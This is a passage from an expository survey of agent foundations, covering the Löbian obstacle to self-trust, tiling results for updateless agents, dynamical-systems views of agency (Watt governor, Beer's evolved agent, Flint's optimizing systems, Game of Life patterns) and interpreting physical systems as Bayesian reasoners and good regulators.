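The trouble is in step 2. Write φ(a) for "action a is at least as good as the successor's default". For every action, the agent has to prove

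$$\Box\,\varphi(a) \rightarrow \varphi(a)$$

If the successor uses the same proof system, then by Löb's theorem the agent can prove this only for actions where it can already prove φ(a). To complete step 2 for every action, it would have to prove that even disastrous actions are at least as good as the default. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem leads to the same obstacle. If we replace φ(a) with "0 = 1", step 2 becomes the claim that the proof system contains no contradiction, which a consistent system of this strength can't prove about itself.

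The agent can still endorse a successor whose actions it can check one by one. But it can't use the general argument, which it needs for a successor it can't predict. In this model, leaving the program unchanged also counts as choosing a successor, so the agent can't use the argument to trust its future self either. Fallenstein and Soares show that the obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it proves that the rewrite is useful.

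Adding step 2 as an axiom makes the proof system inconsistent. The *procrastination paradox* shows what can go wrong. An agent wants someone to press a button eventually but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so waiting is fine. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button. An agent limited to the standard axioms of set theory can't trust its later self in this way, so it presses the button now.

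The known ways round the obstacle give up different things:

- **A tower of proof systems.** Start with the standard axioms, T₀, and let each system Tₙ₊₁ add the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then endorse a successor that uses T₆. But each successor has a weaker proof system, and after seven rewrites the argument runs out.
- **Trust in a limited kind of statement.** Fallenstein found an endless series of sound systems in which each trusts the next, so the agent never runs out. The trust covers only statements that some property holds at every time, where a computer can check any given time. "The AI never destroys the world" can be a statement of this kind, but "someone eventually presses the button" is not. Comparisons of total utility can also take the required form if later utility counts for less and the utilities and weights are computable.
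- **Probabilities instead of proofs.** Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox returns in almost the same form.

### Trust between expected-utility maximisers

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to the problem using probabilities and agents that maximise expected utility. They say a property *tiles* if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it. CDT and EDT don't always tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $10. On tails, she pays the agent $100 if it would have paid her on heads. Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45. But once the coin has landed heads, an agent that follows CDT or EDT refuses, because paying would only lose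 it $10. So before the toss, it would want to turn itself into an agent that pays.

Updateless decision theory avoids this conflict by choosing the response that looks best under the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. If the agent chooses its entire policy in one calculation, it is easy to prove that it has no reason to modify itself, as long as its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. But then it makes no later decisions that it would need to trust.

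The more interesting theorem concerns an agent that works out each response separately and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice. Its memory is wiped in between, but it knows which press it is on. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent gives probability q to the other press being red, its expected payoff in dollars is 5q for red and 10(1 − q) for green, so it presses red whenever q is above 2/3. It might then want to rewrite itself to press green.

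Demski and colleagues assume that no such coordination problems arise, and that each modification changes only one response. The agent knows that it follows the updateless rule, but not which actions the rule will produce. They prove that, under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies it. So it can trust decisions it can't predict, which the agent that relied on proofs could not do.

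The proof makes the especially strong assumption that, before finding its best response, the agent estimates that response's value at least as highly as it would after finding it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call their results mathematical sketches and expect a realistic version to need something like logical induction, which they have not yet made to work with updateless choice.

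A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens this assumption. If the agent's estimate is too low by at most ε, it values a self-modifying action at most ε above the best alternative. The follow-up uses the boundedly rational inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues to show that, under further conditions, the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. But the agent can still make individual errors, and one bad modification can be permanent. Demski and colleagues make the related point that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it never sees all the consequences.

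### Damage as a disturbance

Each of these models handles change in the agent by adding something extra, such as an outcome for breakdowns or a component in each action. A dynamical description doesn't need such an addition because a single state covers the agent and its surroundings. Anything that pushes the system into a different state is a disturbance, whichever part it affects.

Suppose a robot keeps a crate on a shelf. The crate is on the shelf or on the floor, and the robot is working or broken. A working robot puts a fallen crate back, and nothing repairs a broken robot:

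| Present state | Next state |
| --- | --- |
| Crate on shelf, robot working | No change |
| Crate on floor, robot working | Crate on shelf, robot working |
| Crate on shelf, robot broken | No change |
| Crate on floor, robot broken | No change |

If the target is to have the crate on the shelf, the basin contains the first three states. Knocking the crate down and breaking the robot are both just moves from one row to another. The system survives either one alone, but not both together. Someone who watched only the crate wouldn't notice that the robot had broken until the crate next fell. If we add a mechanic who repairs the robot, all four states are in the basin, and we don't have to decide whether the mechanic is part of the agent. (Alex Flint uses *duality* for how far a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it optimizes.)

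Orseau and Ring's model is already close to this. Their ρ is a probabilistic rule for how the state changes, and they add a utility and one choice at the start. In *Towards information based space-time patterns as a foundation for agent representation* (2016), Polani, Biehl and Ikegami argue that any account of agents in dynamical systems has to allow for metabolism and movement. An animal replaces much of its material while alive, so a modeller can't identify it with a fixed set of atoms.

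*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) treats self-modification as a core feature of life, with metamorphosis as one example. A caterpillar's present state leads to the next one without requiring a proof that the moth will be trustworthy. No paradox arises because the two states occur at different times.

Under the same rule, the agent with the rewritten goal would become idle. If it stays idle, idleness is an attractor for it, just as steady work is for the agent that kept its goal. The dynamics alone don't determine which outcome is damage and which is success, so the modeller has to specify which states count as the target.

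## Describing an agent by where its world tends to go

A dynamical description also has to account for what agents do when nothing breaks. In the early 1990s, some cognitive scientists began arguing that dynamical systems explain behaviour better than computer programs do. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used a part of a steam engine as an example to support this view.

### The Watt governor

A steam engine that drives machinery should run at a steady speed, but its load and boiler pressure keep changing. Wheeler (1993) describes the solution usually credited to James Watt in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the valve that lets in steam. When the engine slows down, the arms sink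 and the valve opens.

Van Gelder compared this device with a governor run by a program that would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, the program would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change needed, work out how far to turn the valve, turn it, and start again. Watt's governor has no such stages. Its arms rise while the engine is speeding up, and the valve closes while they rise. Wheeler argues that even a simpler program would have to measure, calculate and act in turn, in answer to the possible objection that van Gelder's program is needlessly elaborate.

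Van Gelder argued against saying that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, because the angle matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily, and the governor matters most when it isn't. The angle also both responds to the speed and controls it, a relation he called *coupling*. In coupled systems, the state of each system sets a *parameter* of the other, which is a quantity that affects how the other changes. The engine's speed is a parameter for the arms, and the angle of the arms sets the valve, which is a parameter for the engine.

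In van Gelder's equation, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle changes as follows:

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = \Omega^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

Ω is the speed of the spindle, g is the strength of gravity, l is the length of the arms, and r is the friction at the hinges. The spin lifts the arms, gravity pulls them down, and friction stops them from swinging forever. They settle where the lift and the pull cancel, at cos θ = g/(lΩ²). This angle is the arms' attractor, and it depends on the engine's speed. For arms 30 cm long, it is 34° at 60 turns a minute and 62° at 80. If the engine speeds up from 60 to 80, the arms start rising towards 62°. But the valve closes as they rise, which slows the engine and lowers the attractor.

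Van Gelder argued that minds may work more like the governor than like the program, because people also have to deal with surroundings that keep changing. In a passage quoted in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, he and Robert Port describe the cognitive system as "the whole system comprised of nervous system, body, and environment". The governor is weak evidence for such a general claim, since its one job does not require it to tell things apart or remember them. A dynamical description also doesn't exclude other descriptions. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, 2020) redescribes the same governor as a device that makes predictions.

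### An agent that catches circles

Randall Beer applied the idea to tasks closer to thinking. *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (Beer, 1995) models an agent and its environment as two coupled systems that together produce the agent's behaviour. The agent fits its environment if their joint path meets some condition, such as keeping the agent alive.

In 2003 Beer published *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, a detailed analysis of one simulated agent. The agent slides left and right while objects fall towards it at a constant speed. Its eye consists of seven rays, which detect how near an object is, and its controller has 14 simulated neurons. Beer produced the controller with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies a population of candidates and keeps the better ones. Candidates scored well if they ended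 up under circles and far from diamonds. After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 starting positions used in its evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones.

The agent first moves until the object is centred above it, then sweeps back and forth. If the object is a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent stops beneath it, but if it is a diamond, the agent moves away. Beer tested the agent on other shapes and found that it responds mainly to width. It switched from catching to avoiding at about 33 units, between the widths of the circle (30) and the diamond (about 42).

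Beer also replaced the circle with a diamond, or the reverse, partway through the fall. As he made the change later and later, the outcome switched between catching and avoiding several times. The agent reliably stuck to its original response only when the change came after that response was almost complete. Beer concluded that it makes little sense to look for a decision that comes before the movement.

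The state of the whole system consists of 16 numbers, one for each neuron and two for the object's position relative to the agent. Beer plotted the paths of the 24 trials using three of these numbers. The paths formed two bundles that wound around each other, one for objects that started on the left and one for those that started on the right. For circles, the bundles crossed three times and then merged at the midline, which meant that the agent caught the circle. When the object was wider, the bundles unwound.

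This explained why the agent mistakenly caught some shapes about 40 units wide, although it avoided narrower and wider ones. At that width, the bundles merged where they would otherwise have crossed for the third time. Beer predicted that wider diamonds would cause two more ranges of mistaken catches, one for each remaining crossing. He found one from about 48 to 55 units and another starting at about 59.

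To explain why the bundles wind, Beer had to separate the agent from its environment. For each point in the agent's view, he calculated the speed the agent would settle at if the object stayed there. In a real trial the object keeps moving and the neurons take time to respond, so the agent lags behind this speed and overshoots the midline, which produces the sweeps. Beer then traced the effect to particular neurons and correctly predicted that briefly cutting one connection at the right moment would make the agent avoid circles.

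The description of the whole system therefore led to correct predictions before anyone drew a boundary between agent and environment, but explaining the pattern required drawing one. The evidence comes from a single agent, and Beer left open whether other agents evolved for the same task work the same way.

### What makes a system an optimizing system

Beer started with a task and selected an agent that could do it. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint instead asks which systems in general move towards a goal. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a broad basin of starting states, despite disturbances.

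Many systems don't meet this definition. If someone moves one of the balls rolling around a billiard table, all of them may come to rest in different places. A satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't bring back water that is already outside, so the basin is no bigger than the target.

Flint proposes three measures for systems that qualify:

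- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can recover from, and how large they can be.
- **Duality** is how separate the optimizing part is from what it optimizes.
- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target without making it less robust.

| System | Robustness | Duality | Retargetability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball in a valley | Recovers from a push, but not from being cut into a cube | No separate part steers the ball | Low: someone would have to reshape the valley |
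| Tree | Regrows after losing leaves, branches or even its trunk | None: the whole tree grows | Intermediate: new leaf shapes need new DNA in every cell |
| Robot moving a vase | Recovers if someone moves the vase, but not if they cut a vital wire | High: the robot moves the vase | High: a few bits of memory can change the destination |

Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley can improve the system on one measure and worsen it on another. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it, so the system recovers from more disturbances. But a single flipped bit may now disable the robot, and a changed sign in its code may make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint suggests that this second kind of change, which moves the system's target but leaves it robust, may point to something like the concept of an agent.

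The definition applies to the whole system, so it does not require every part to have a goal. Daniel Filan asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer whose goal is money, since the person couldn't work to earn money without it. Flint replied that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, but that asking which organ does the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

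### How far the basin extends

Flint's main computational example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². With a step size of 0.05, the rule is

$$x \;\rightarrow\; x - 0.05\cdot 4x(x^2-2)$$

Starting from 1, the estimate goes to 1.2, 1.334 and 1.393, then approaches √2 (about 1.414). Flint points out that the program still works if someone overwrites the estimate during the run. If they change it to 2, the next value is 1.2, and the program continues as before. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote an important variable like this.

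Flint also writes that the first estimate "can be any number whatsoever", which is wrong. Some other changes have quite different results:

| Estimate changed to | Next values | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 | √2 |
| −1 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393 | −√2 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Stays at 0 |
| 3 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393 | −√2 |
| 4 | −7.2, 64.6, about −54,000 | Grows without limit |

Every starting number between 0 and √7, about 2.65, leads to √2. Starting numbers further from zero than √12, about 3.46, diverge. If the starting number is between 2.65 and 3.46, the estimate jumps across zero, and the root it reaches depends on exactly where it started. The program in Flint's essay uses a smaller step of 0.001, which widens the range of starting numbers that lead to √2, but small negative numbers still lead to −√2, and numbers beyond about 22.4 in either direction still diverge.

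The claim that "the program corrects changes to its estimate" is too vague to be true or false. The program corrects a change to 2 but not a change to 4. After a change to −1, it succeeds if the target is either square root of 2, but fails if the target is only √2. A description of an optimizing system therefore has to give the extent of the basin along with the target.

The description also has to specify which variables the disturbance may affect. If the step size changes from 0.05 to 1 when the estimate is 1, the estimate jumps to 5, then to −455, and diverges. If the 2 in the rule changes to a 3, the program settles on √3 instead, so the program is easy to retarget. Beer's agent has similar limits. It catches most circles that start within the range it evolved for, but it avoids any that start too far to one side.

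### Robust patterns in the Game of Life

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar gave robustness and retargetability more exact definitions in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. They chose Conway's Game of Life because its rule is simple and it has no built-in boundary between agent and environment. An agent is a finite pattern p, and a *context* c is a state of the whole grid. Copying p into c, with a one-cell border of dead cells around it, gives the starting state c(p).

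Let P be a set of target states and C a set of contexts. The pattern p is *robust* for P within C if

$$\text{for every } c \in C,\ \text{the run that starts from } c(p) \text{ reaches a state in } P$$

The basin of attraction is the largest set C for which this holds. A pattern seems more like an optimizing system when C is larger and P is smaller.

Krakovna and Kumar work through several known patterns by hand:

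- An *eater* absorbs a glider that arrives along the right path and then returns to its original shape. If the contexts each contain such a glider and nothing else, the grid always ends up with the eater alone. They compare this to a ball in a valley.
- A *glider* is like the satellite. A collision can redirect it, and nothing brings it back to its old path.
- A *block*, a square of four live cells, is like the bottle cap, because it stays as it is without producing any more specific outcome.

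They also imagine an eater that would move around looking for patterns to absorb, much as the robot adds to what gravity does for the ball.

A pattern is *retargetable* for a set of targets if, for each target, a small change makes the pattern robust for that target within the same contexts. For example, rotating a glider gun, which keeps sending out gliders, can aim it at any quarter of the grid. Changing the input to a pattern that works as a computer changes the output it writes.

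The computer also shows why a pattern that is easier to retarget may be harder to make robust. Something in the context, such as a passing glider, might alter the input and send the pattern toward a different target. Krakovna and Kumar leave open how general this conflict is. They also have no settled way to measure the size of a change. Rotating a glider gun, for example, takes a short instruction but alters many cells.

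The empty grid caused a more basic problem. A live cell survives only if it has two or three live neighbours, so one or two stray cells on an empty grid vanish at the next step. Many starting states therefore lead to the empty grid, and Krakovna and Kumar at first counted it as an optimizing system. But stray cells also vanish in the empty space around any finite pattern. By this standard every finite pattern would be an optimizing system, so they withdrew the example.

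A commenter on the post was willing to accept this result, and described a universe in which people go about their lives on Earth while gravity pulls two planets together 20 light years away. The planets make the whole universe an optimizing system, whatever the people do. The commenter suggested treating parts that don't affect each other as separate systems.

One way to apply this suggestion is to remove a pattern and see whether the rest of the grid still reaches the target. The stray cells vanish with or without an eater nearby, but a glider travels forever unless something stops it. So the eater helps remove the glider but not the stray cells. The modeller has to say which cells belong to the eater, so this test brings back a boundary. Krakovna and Kumar's definition also needs a boundary, but only at the start of each run, when someone copies the pattern into the context. After that,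 the rule applies to the whole grid.

### Does everything that settles count?

Under Flint's definition, nearly anything with an attractor is an optimizing system, including a ball that rolls downhill. This seems too broad, since people usually care about optimization that is surprising or impressive. The research group Dovetail, in *Defining optimization*, accepts that attractors are optimizers and treats agents as a more interesting kind. Flint also treats optimization as a matter of degree. This position is consistent, but calling something an optimizing system then conveys little unless we also say how robust it is or how easily it changes target.

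Another objection is that a modeller can choose the target after seeing what happens. One can say that any system was optimizing for whatever state it ended in, just as some utility function fits any series of choices. Flint's definition excludes the crudest versions of this because it requires other starting states to lead to the same target, and billiard balls that started differently would end up in different positions.

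But a modeller could choose a different target for the billiard table: all the balls at rest, regardless of their positions. Friction brings the table to this target from every starting state, including after someone moves a ball. States with every speed at zero are a vanishingly small fraction of all the possible combinations of positions and speeds, so the table qualifies under this target. Flint considers where the balls stop, and therefore uses the table as an example of a system that doesn't qualify.

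A modeller can guard against invented targets by naming the target and the basin in advance, then testing starting states that weren't used to choose them. Beer did something similar when he predicted which wider diamonds his agent would catch. Such a test rules out false claims about where a system tends to go, but not trivial ones. The billiard table would still pass, because friction does bring the balls to rest.

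How long a system runs also matters. Flint notes that any of these systems would run out of power and decay into a uniform gas if sealed in a chamber for long enough. *Defining optimization* describes a related problem with *ergodic* systems, whose paths eventually spread out over the whole state space and so don't stay in a small target set. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or requiring the system to head for its target only up to some time T. Beer's agent also needs a time limit, because the object never stops falling in his equations. The whole system therefore has no attractor, and the catch counts only at the moment the object reaches the agent.

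### When the agent does not know its world

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, objects that Flint's definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer a whole class of worlds towards some outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Bacteria spread and a warming climate may keep warming, but neither has this ability in Kosoy's sense. Flint presents optimizing systems as a better starting point for studying embedded agents than the idea of a separate optimizer. Kosoy replies that the main difficulty with embedded agents is arguably defining learning without separating the agent from the world, and that a definition without learning can't help with this.

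One reply is to make the unknown facts part of the starting state. Suppose a robot has to open a door with two buttons. In some buildings the left button works, and in others the right one does. The wiring never changes during a run, but it is still part of the state. Consider three robots:

- The first always presses the left button, so its basin includes only half of the buildings.
- The second presses left, tries right if the door stays shut, and from then on uses the button that worked. Its basin includes all of the buildings.
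- The third always presses both buttons, and its basin also includes all of them.

A wide basin can therefore represent success in a whole class of worlds. But the second and third robots have the same target and basin, even though only the second learns which world it is in. To tell them apart, a modeller has to look inside them and find that the second robot's memory comes to match the wiring. That is a step towards reading beliefs from the dynamics, which Flint's three measures don't attempt. So Kosoy's objection holds against the measures, but not against describing the agent and its world as one dynamical system.

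Kosoy also points out that agents usually have graded preferences, whereas a state is either in the target set or not. Flint's example of earning money has this problem, because there is no highest possible bank balance. A modeller could use a series of targets, such as balances of at least $1,000 and at least $2,000, and find the basin of each. This would show which balances the system reaches from which starting states, but not how much risk is worth taking for a higher balance.

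### Comparing one act with another

The dynamical description avoids two problems that an embedded agent causes for decision theory. A modeller can say where a system tends to go without first deciding which part of it is the agent. They also never have to suppose that an agent does something it will not do, because each starting state has its own future. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, one can start the world with the agent's hand already on the ten-dollar bill and let the rule run, and the agent gets $10. This creates no contradiction, because it changes the starting state rather than assuming something false about what the original program outputs.

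The modeller still has to choose which states to compare. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the modeller can change one twin's hand so that it defects, which is the comparison CDT favours, or change the program that both twins run, which is the one FDT favours. The rule for how states change gives the correct future in both cases, but it doesn't determine which comparison is right.

Nor can a basin show which of two designs is better. Suppose one robot delivers its parcel from 90% of the starting states and wrecks the building from the other 10%. Another delivers it from 80% and otherwise stops harmlessly. The first has the wider basin for the target "parcel delivered". But if each starting state is equally likely, a delivery is worth 10, a harmless stop 0 and a wrecked building −100, the expected utilities are:

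- First robot: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1
- Second robot: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The second robot is better by this standard, but only because the calculation uses a probability for each starting state and a utility for each outcome, which Flint's definition doesn't include. Orseau and Ring included both when they ranked starting programs.

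## Reading beliefs and goals off a physical system

In the comparison of the two delivery robots, the modeller supplied the probabilities and utilities. But a robot may also have beliefs and goals of its own, stored in its circuits. To find them, the modeller needs a rule that maps a physical state, such as a pattern of charges in a memory chip, to a belief, and a way to check that the rule makes sense.

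### A counter that judges a coin

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) starts with a *machine*, a system whose internal state changes in response to inputs. A modeller interprets the machine by adding a *model* and an *interpretation map*. The model φ(s | h) gives the probability of each input s under each hypothesis h about the outside world. The interpretation map ψ(h | y) gives the probability that the machine assigns to h when its internal state is y.

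Suppose the machine is in state y, receives input s and moves to state y′. If the hypotheses concern something that doesn't change, such as the bias of a coin, the interpretation is consistent when

$$\psi(h\mid y)\,\varphi(s\mid h)=\psi_S(s\mid y)\,\psi(h\mid y')$$

Here ψ_S(s | y) is the probability of s under the belief previously assigned to the machine, averaged over the hypotheses. The equation requires the belief assigned to the new state to be the one that Bayes' rule gives once s is observed. A more general version covers hidden facts that change over time.

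In one of their examples, the machine stores a single number, d, the number of heads so far minus the number of tails. Suppose a modeller interprets the machine as inferring whether a coin's probability of heads is 0.7 or 0.3, starting with equal belief in each. Each heads multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each tails divides them by 7/3. At d = 2 the odds are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, so the machine's belief in 0.7 is 0.845. If the next flip is heads, the left side of the equation is 0.845 × 0.7 = 0.591. The right side is the probability the machine gave heads, 0.638, times its belief in 0.7 at d = 3, 0.927, which is also 0.591.

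The modeller can equally well read the same machine as judging between 0.6 and 0.4. The odds at d = 2 are then (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, and the belief in 0.6 is 0.692. Both readings are consistent at every value of d:

| d | Belief in 0.7 (rather than 0.3) | Chance of heads next | Belief in 0.6 (rather than 0.4) | Chance of heads next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.300 | 0.420 | 0.400 | 0.480 |
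| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.580 | 0.600 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 0.538 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.671 | 0.771 | 0.554 |

The condition excludes some readings. For example, the counter can't be read as judging between biases of 0.7 and 0.4, because a heads followed by a tails returns d to its previous value, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply the odds in favour of 0.7 by 0.21/0.24. A machine that stores the two counts separately could support that reading. Virgo and colleagues show that such a machine can also be read as having beliefs about every possible bias between 0 and 1, and that the counter's readings apply to it too, because its two counts determine d.

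The condition does not refer to the actual coin. If the coin alternates, starting with heads, d alternates between 0 and 1, and the belief in 0.7 alternates between 0.5 and 0.7. Like the Bayesian agent that faced such a coin earlier, the machine never detects the pattern, but its beliefs are still consistent. Virgo and colleagues want to allow for this because a system that reasons well in one environment may keep reasoning the same way after someone moves it to another.

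Requiring exact Bayesian updates makes the theory fragile. For machines with separate states, the condition depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. If every state can follow every other state after any input, then every state must have the same belief, because each has to match the same posterior. So if an electrical fault could move d from any value to any other, even once in a billion steps, the counter would have no informative reading, and real memory chips do sometimes fail. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate reasoning, but leave them to later work.

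### Adding actions and goals

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the idea to machines that act. The machine's output now depends on its internal state, and the modeller supplies an entire POMDP, including its hidden states and rewards. Two conditions must hold. The beliefs must follow Bayes' rule, with the machine's outputs counted as actions. And the output ω(m) in each internal state m must be the best action for the belief assigned to that state:

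$$\omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m))$$

Here π\* is an optimal policy for the POMDP. Biehl and Virgo propose to use the word "agent" for the machine together with such a POMDP. The machine never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation. To show that suitable machines exist, they build one from the known solution to a small problem by Edward Sondik. Its internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability of one of two hidden states, and its output switches when that number reaches 0.1188.

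Suppose the counter guesses heads when d is positive and tails otherwise, and each correct guess earns a reward of 1. Guessing doesn't affect the coin, so the best guess is always the more likely side. Whether the counter is read as judging between 0.7 and 0.3 or between 0.6 and 0.4, heads is more likely when d is positive, tails is more likely when d is negative, and the two are equally likely at 0. The counter's guesses are therefore optimal under both readings.

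A different action can distinguish the readings if the machine's goal is held fixed. Suppose the machine can pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next flip is heads, and that it buys whenever d is 2 or more. If its goal is to make money, this is optimal when the possible biases are 0.7 and 0.3, because the chance of heads first exceeds 60% at d = 2. When the biases are 0.6 and 0.4, the chance of heads never reaches 60%, so the machine should never buy. A modeller can still keep the 0.6 and 0.4 reading by changing the goal. If a win is worth 1.13 to the machine instead of 1, the ticket is worth 0.588 at d = 1 and 0.608 at d = 2, compared with a price of 0.60, so it is again optimal to start buying at d = 2.

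Biehl and Virgo's test applies to the finished machine, however it came to exist, whereas Kenton and colleagues' method excluded the thermostat unless the modeller also included its designer. Because Biehl and Virgo's test ignores the machine's history and surroundings, an interpretation can include actions with no physical counterpart. For example, a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences the hidden state. Biehl and Virgo also assume that someone has already separated the machine from its surroundings and listed its inputs and outputs. If the machine is a driver and the list leaves out wine, the interpretation cannot include wine's effect on her.

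### Beliefs that a thermostat needs

A modeller can also start from a system that succeeds at some task and derive beliefs from its success. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues do this for deterministic systems in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). The beliefs they derive are lists of possibilities without probabilities.

A thermostat with two states, on and off, is in a room whose temperature is a whole number of degrees. Each minute the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The sensor then reports "low" at 20 degrees or less, "middle" at 21, and "high" at 22 or more. The thermostat switches on after "low", switches off after "high", and stays as it is after "middle".

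The modeller first chooses a *good set*, the combined states of thermostat and room that count as acceptable. Suppose these are all the states with a temperature from 20 to 22:

| Thermostat and room now | One minute later |
| --- | --- |
| On, 20 | On, 21 |
| On, 21 | Off, 22 |
| On, 22 | Off, 23 (too hot) |
| Off, 22 | Off, 21 |
| Off, 21 | On, 20 |
| Off, 20 | On, 19 (too cold) |

A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside. Here it consists of four states: on at 20 or 21, and off at 21 or 22. A system that has a regulating set is a *good regulator*. If R is the regulating set, the belief assigned to a thermostat state x is the set of room states y that can go with it:

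$$\psi(x)=\{\,y : (x,y)\in R\,\}$$

When the thermostat is on, it "believes" that the temperature is 20 or 21, and when it is off, that the temperature is 21 or 22. These beliefs change sensibly. Someone who knew that the heater was on and the temperature was 20 or 21 would expect 21 or 22 next. If the sensor then reported "high", they would conclude that the temperature was 22. The thermostat switches off in this case, and its new belief includes 22. If the sensor reported "middle", they would conclude that the temperature was exactly 21, whereas the thermostat stays on and so still allows for 20 as well. Virgo and colleagues permit this kind of forgetting, but they don't let a new belief rule out anything that the old belief and the evidence leave open.

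They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when a modeller can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently, are not contradictory in at least one state, and imply in every state that its goal is met. The proof matches each part of the interpretation to a property of the regulating set. The beliefs change consistently because the system never leaves the set, some belief is not contradictory because the set is not empty, and the beliefs imply that the goal is met because the set lies inside the good set.

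The modeller's choices affect the result here too. If the good set runs from 19 to 23 degrees, the same four states form a regulating set, but so does a larger set of eight. With the larger set, a thermostat that is on believes only that the temperature is from 19 to 22. The definition of a good regulator also treats the thermostat and the room almost alike, so a modeller could call the room the agent and say that at 20 degrees the room believes the heater is on.

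Some of the models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief is the entire regulating set and never changes, however complicated the door's surroundings are. Virgo and colleagues accept that the theorem covers the doorstop, but see little reason to take its beliefs seriously. They put a detective at the other extreme, because her state changes with each clue and her next move depends on what she has found. They leave open how to measure where a system falls between the two. Until someone does, we can conclude from the fact that a system "has a model" only that it can succeed in some environment from some starting state.

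### Must a good controller be a model?

The theorem takes its name from a 1970 paper in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. By a model they meant something that behaves like a simplified copy. Virgo and colleagues say that the proof covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that Conant and Ashby proved only that a regulator must respond to each state in a fixed way if it makes its environment as predictable as possible. Such a regulator could respond to every state in the same way, so it need not model its environment.

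Control theorists have a related result, the *internal model principle*. Suppose a motor pushes a cart left and right in alternate seconds, and a controller keeps the cart still by pushing the opposite way. Once the controller is in step, it no longer has to look at the cart, and its own state alternates just as the motor's does. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, identify four assumptions behind the general result:

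- The environment, like the motor, runs by itself and disturbs the thing that the controller is trying to control.
- From any starting state, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
- Once there, the controller no longer responds to what it controls.
- Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

Baltieri and colleagues prove from the first three assumptions that the controller is a simplified copy of the whole system, including the controller itself. They need the fourth to conclude that it copies the environment in particular, and they find that assumption hard to justify. The third assumption is also strong. A thermostat violates it, because even at acceptable temperatures it must keep reading the sensor to switch at the right time, but the good regulator theorem still applies to it.

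Baltieri and colleagues also connect this kind of model to interpretation maps. If several states of the world correspond to one state of the controller, then when the controller is in that state, its belief is the list of those world states. They prove that these beliefs update consistently, but the controller ignores all its observations and no two of its beliefs overlap. The thermostat's beliefs do overlap, since both include 21 degrees, and they depend on its sensor. Interpretation maps therefore allow a wider range of models than the internal model principle does.

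### Which description predicts better

All these methods require the modeller to know how the system works inside. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that needs only its behaviour. Taking the *intentional stance* means ignoring a system's physical workings and treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, it is reasonable to call something an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour better than a physical description does. Simon McGregor and colleagues have worked on expressing this idea mathematically, and interpretation maps came from the same research programme. Biehl and Virgo cite *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau, S. M. McGill and Shane Legg, for a way to make the comparison quantitative.

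For example, a robot starts each of ten trials in the middle of a room that has a different object at each of its four walls. It always goes east, where its charger is. We could describe the robot as always going in the same direction, out of four possible directions, or as always seeking the same object, out of four possible objects. Both descriptions predict the ten trials equally well, so the evidence doesn't favour either.

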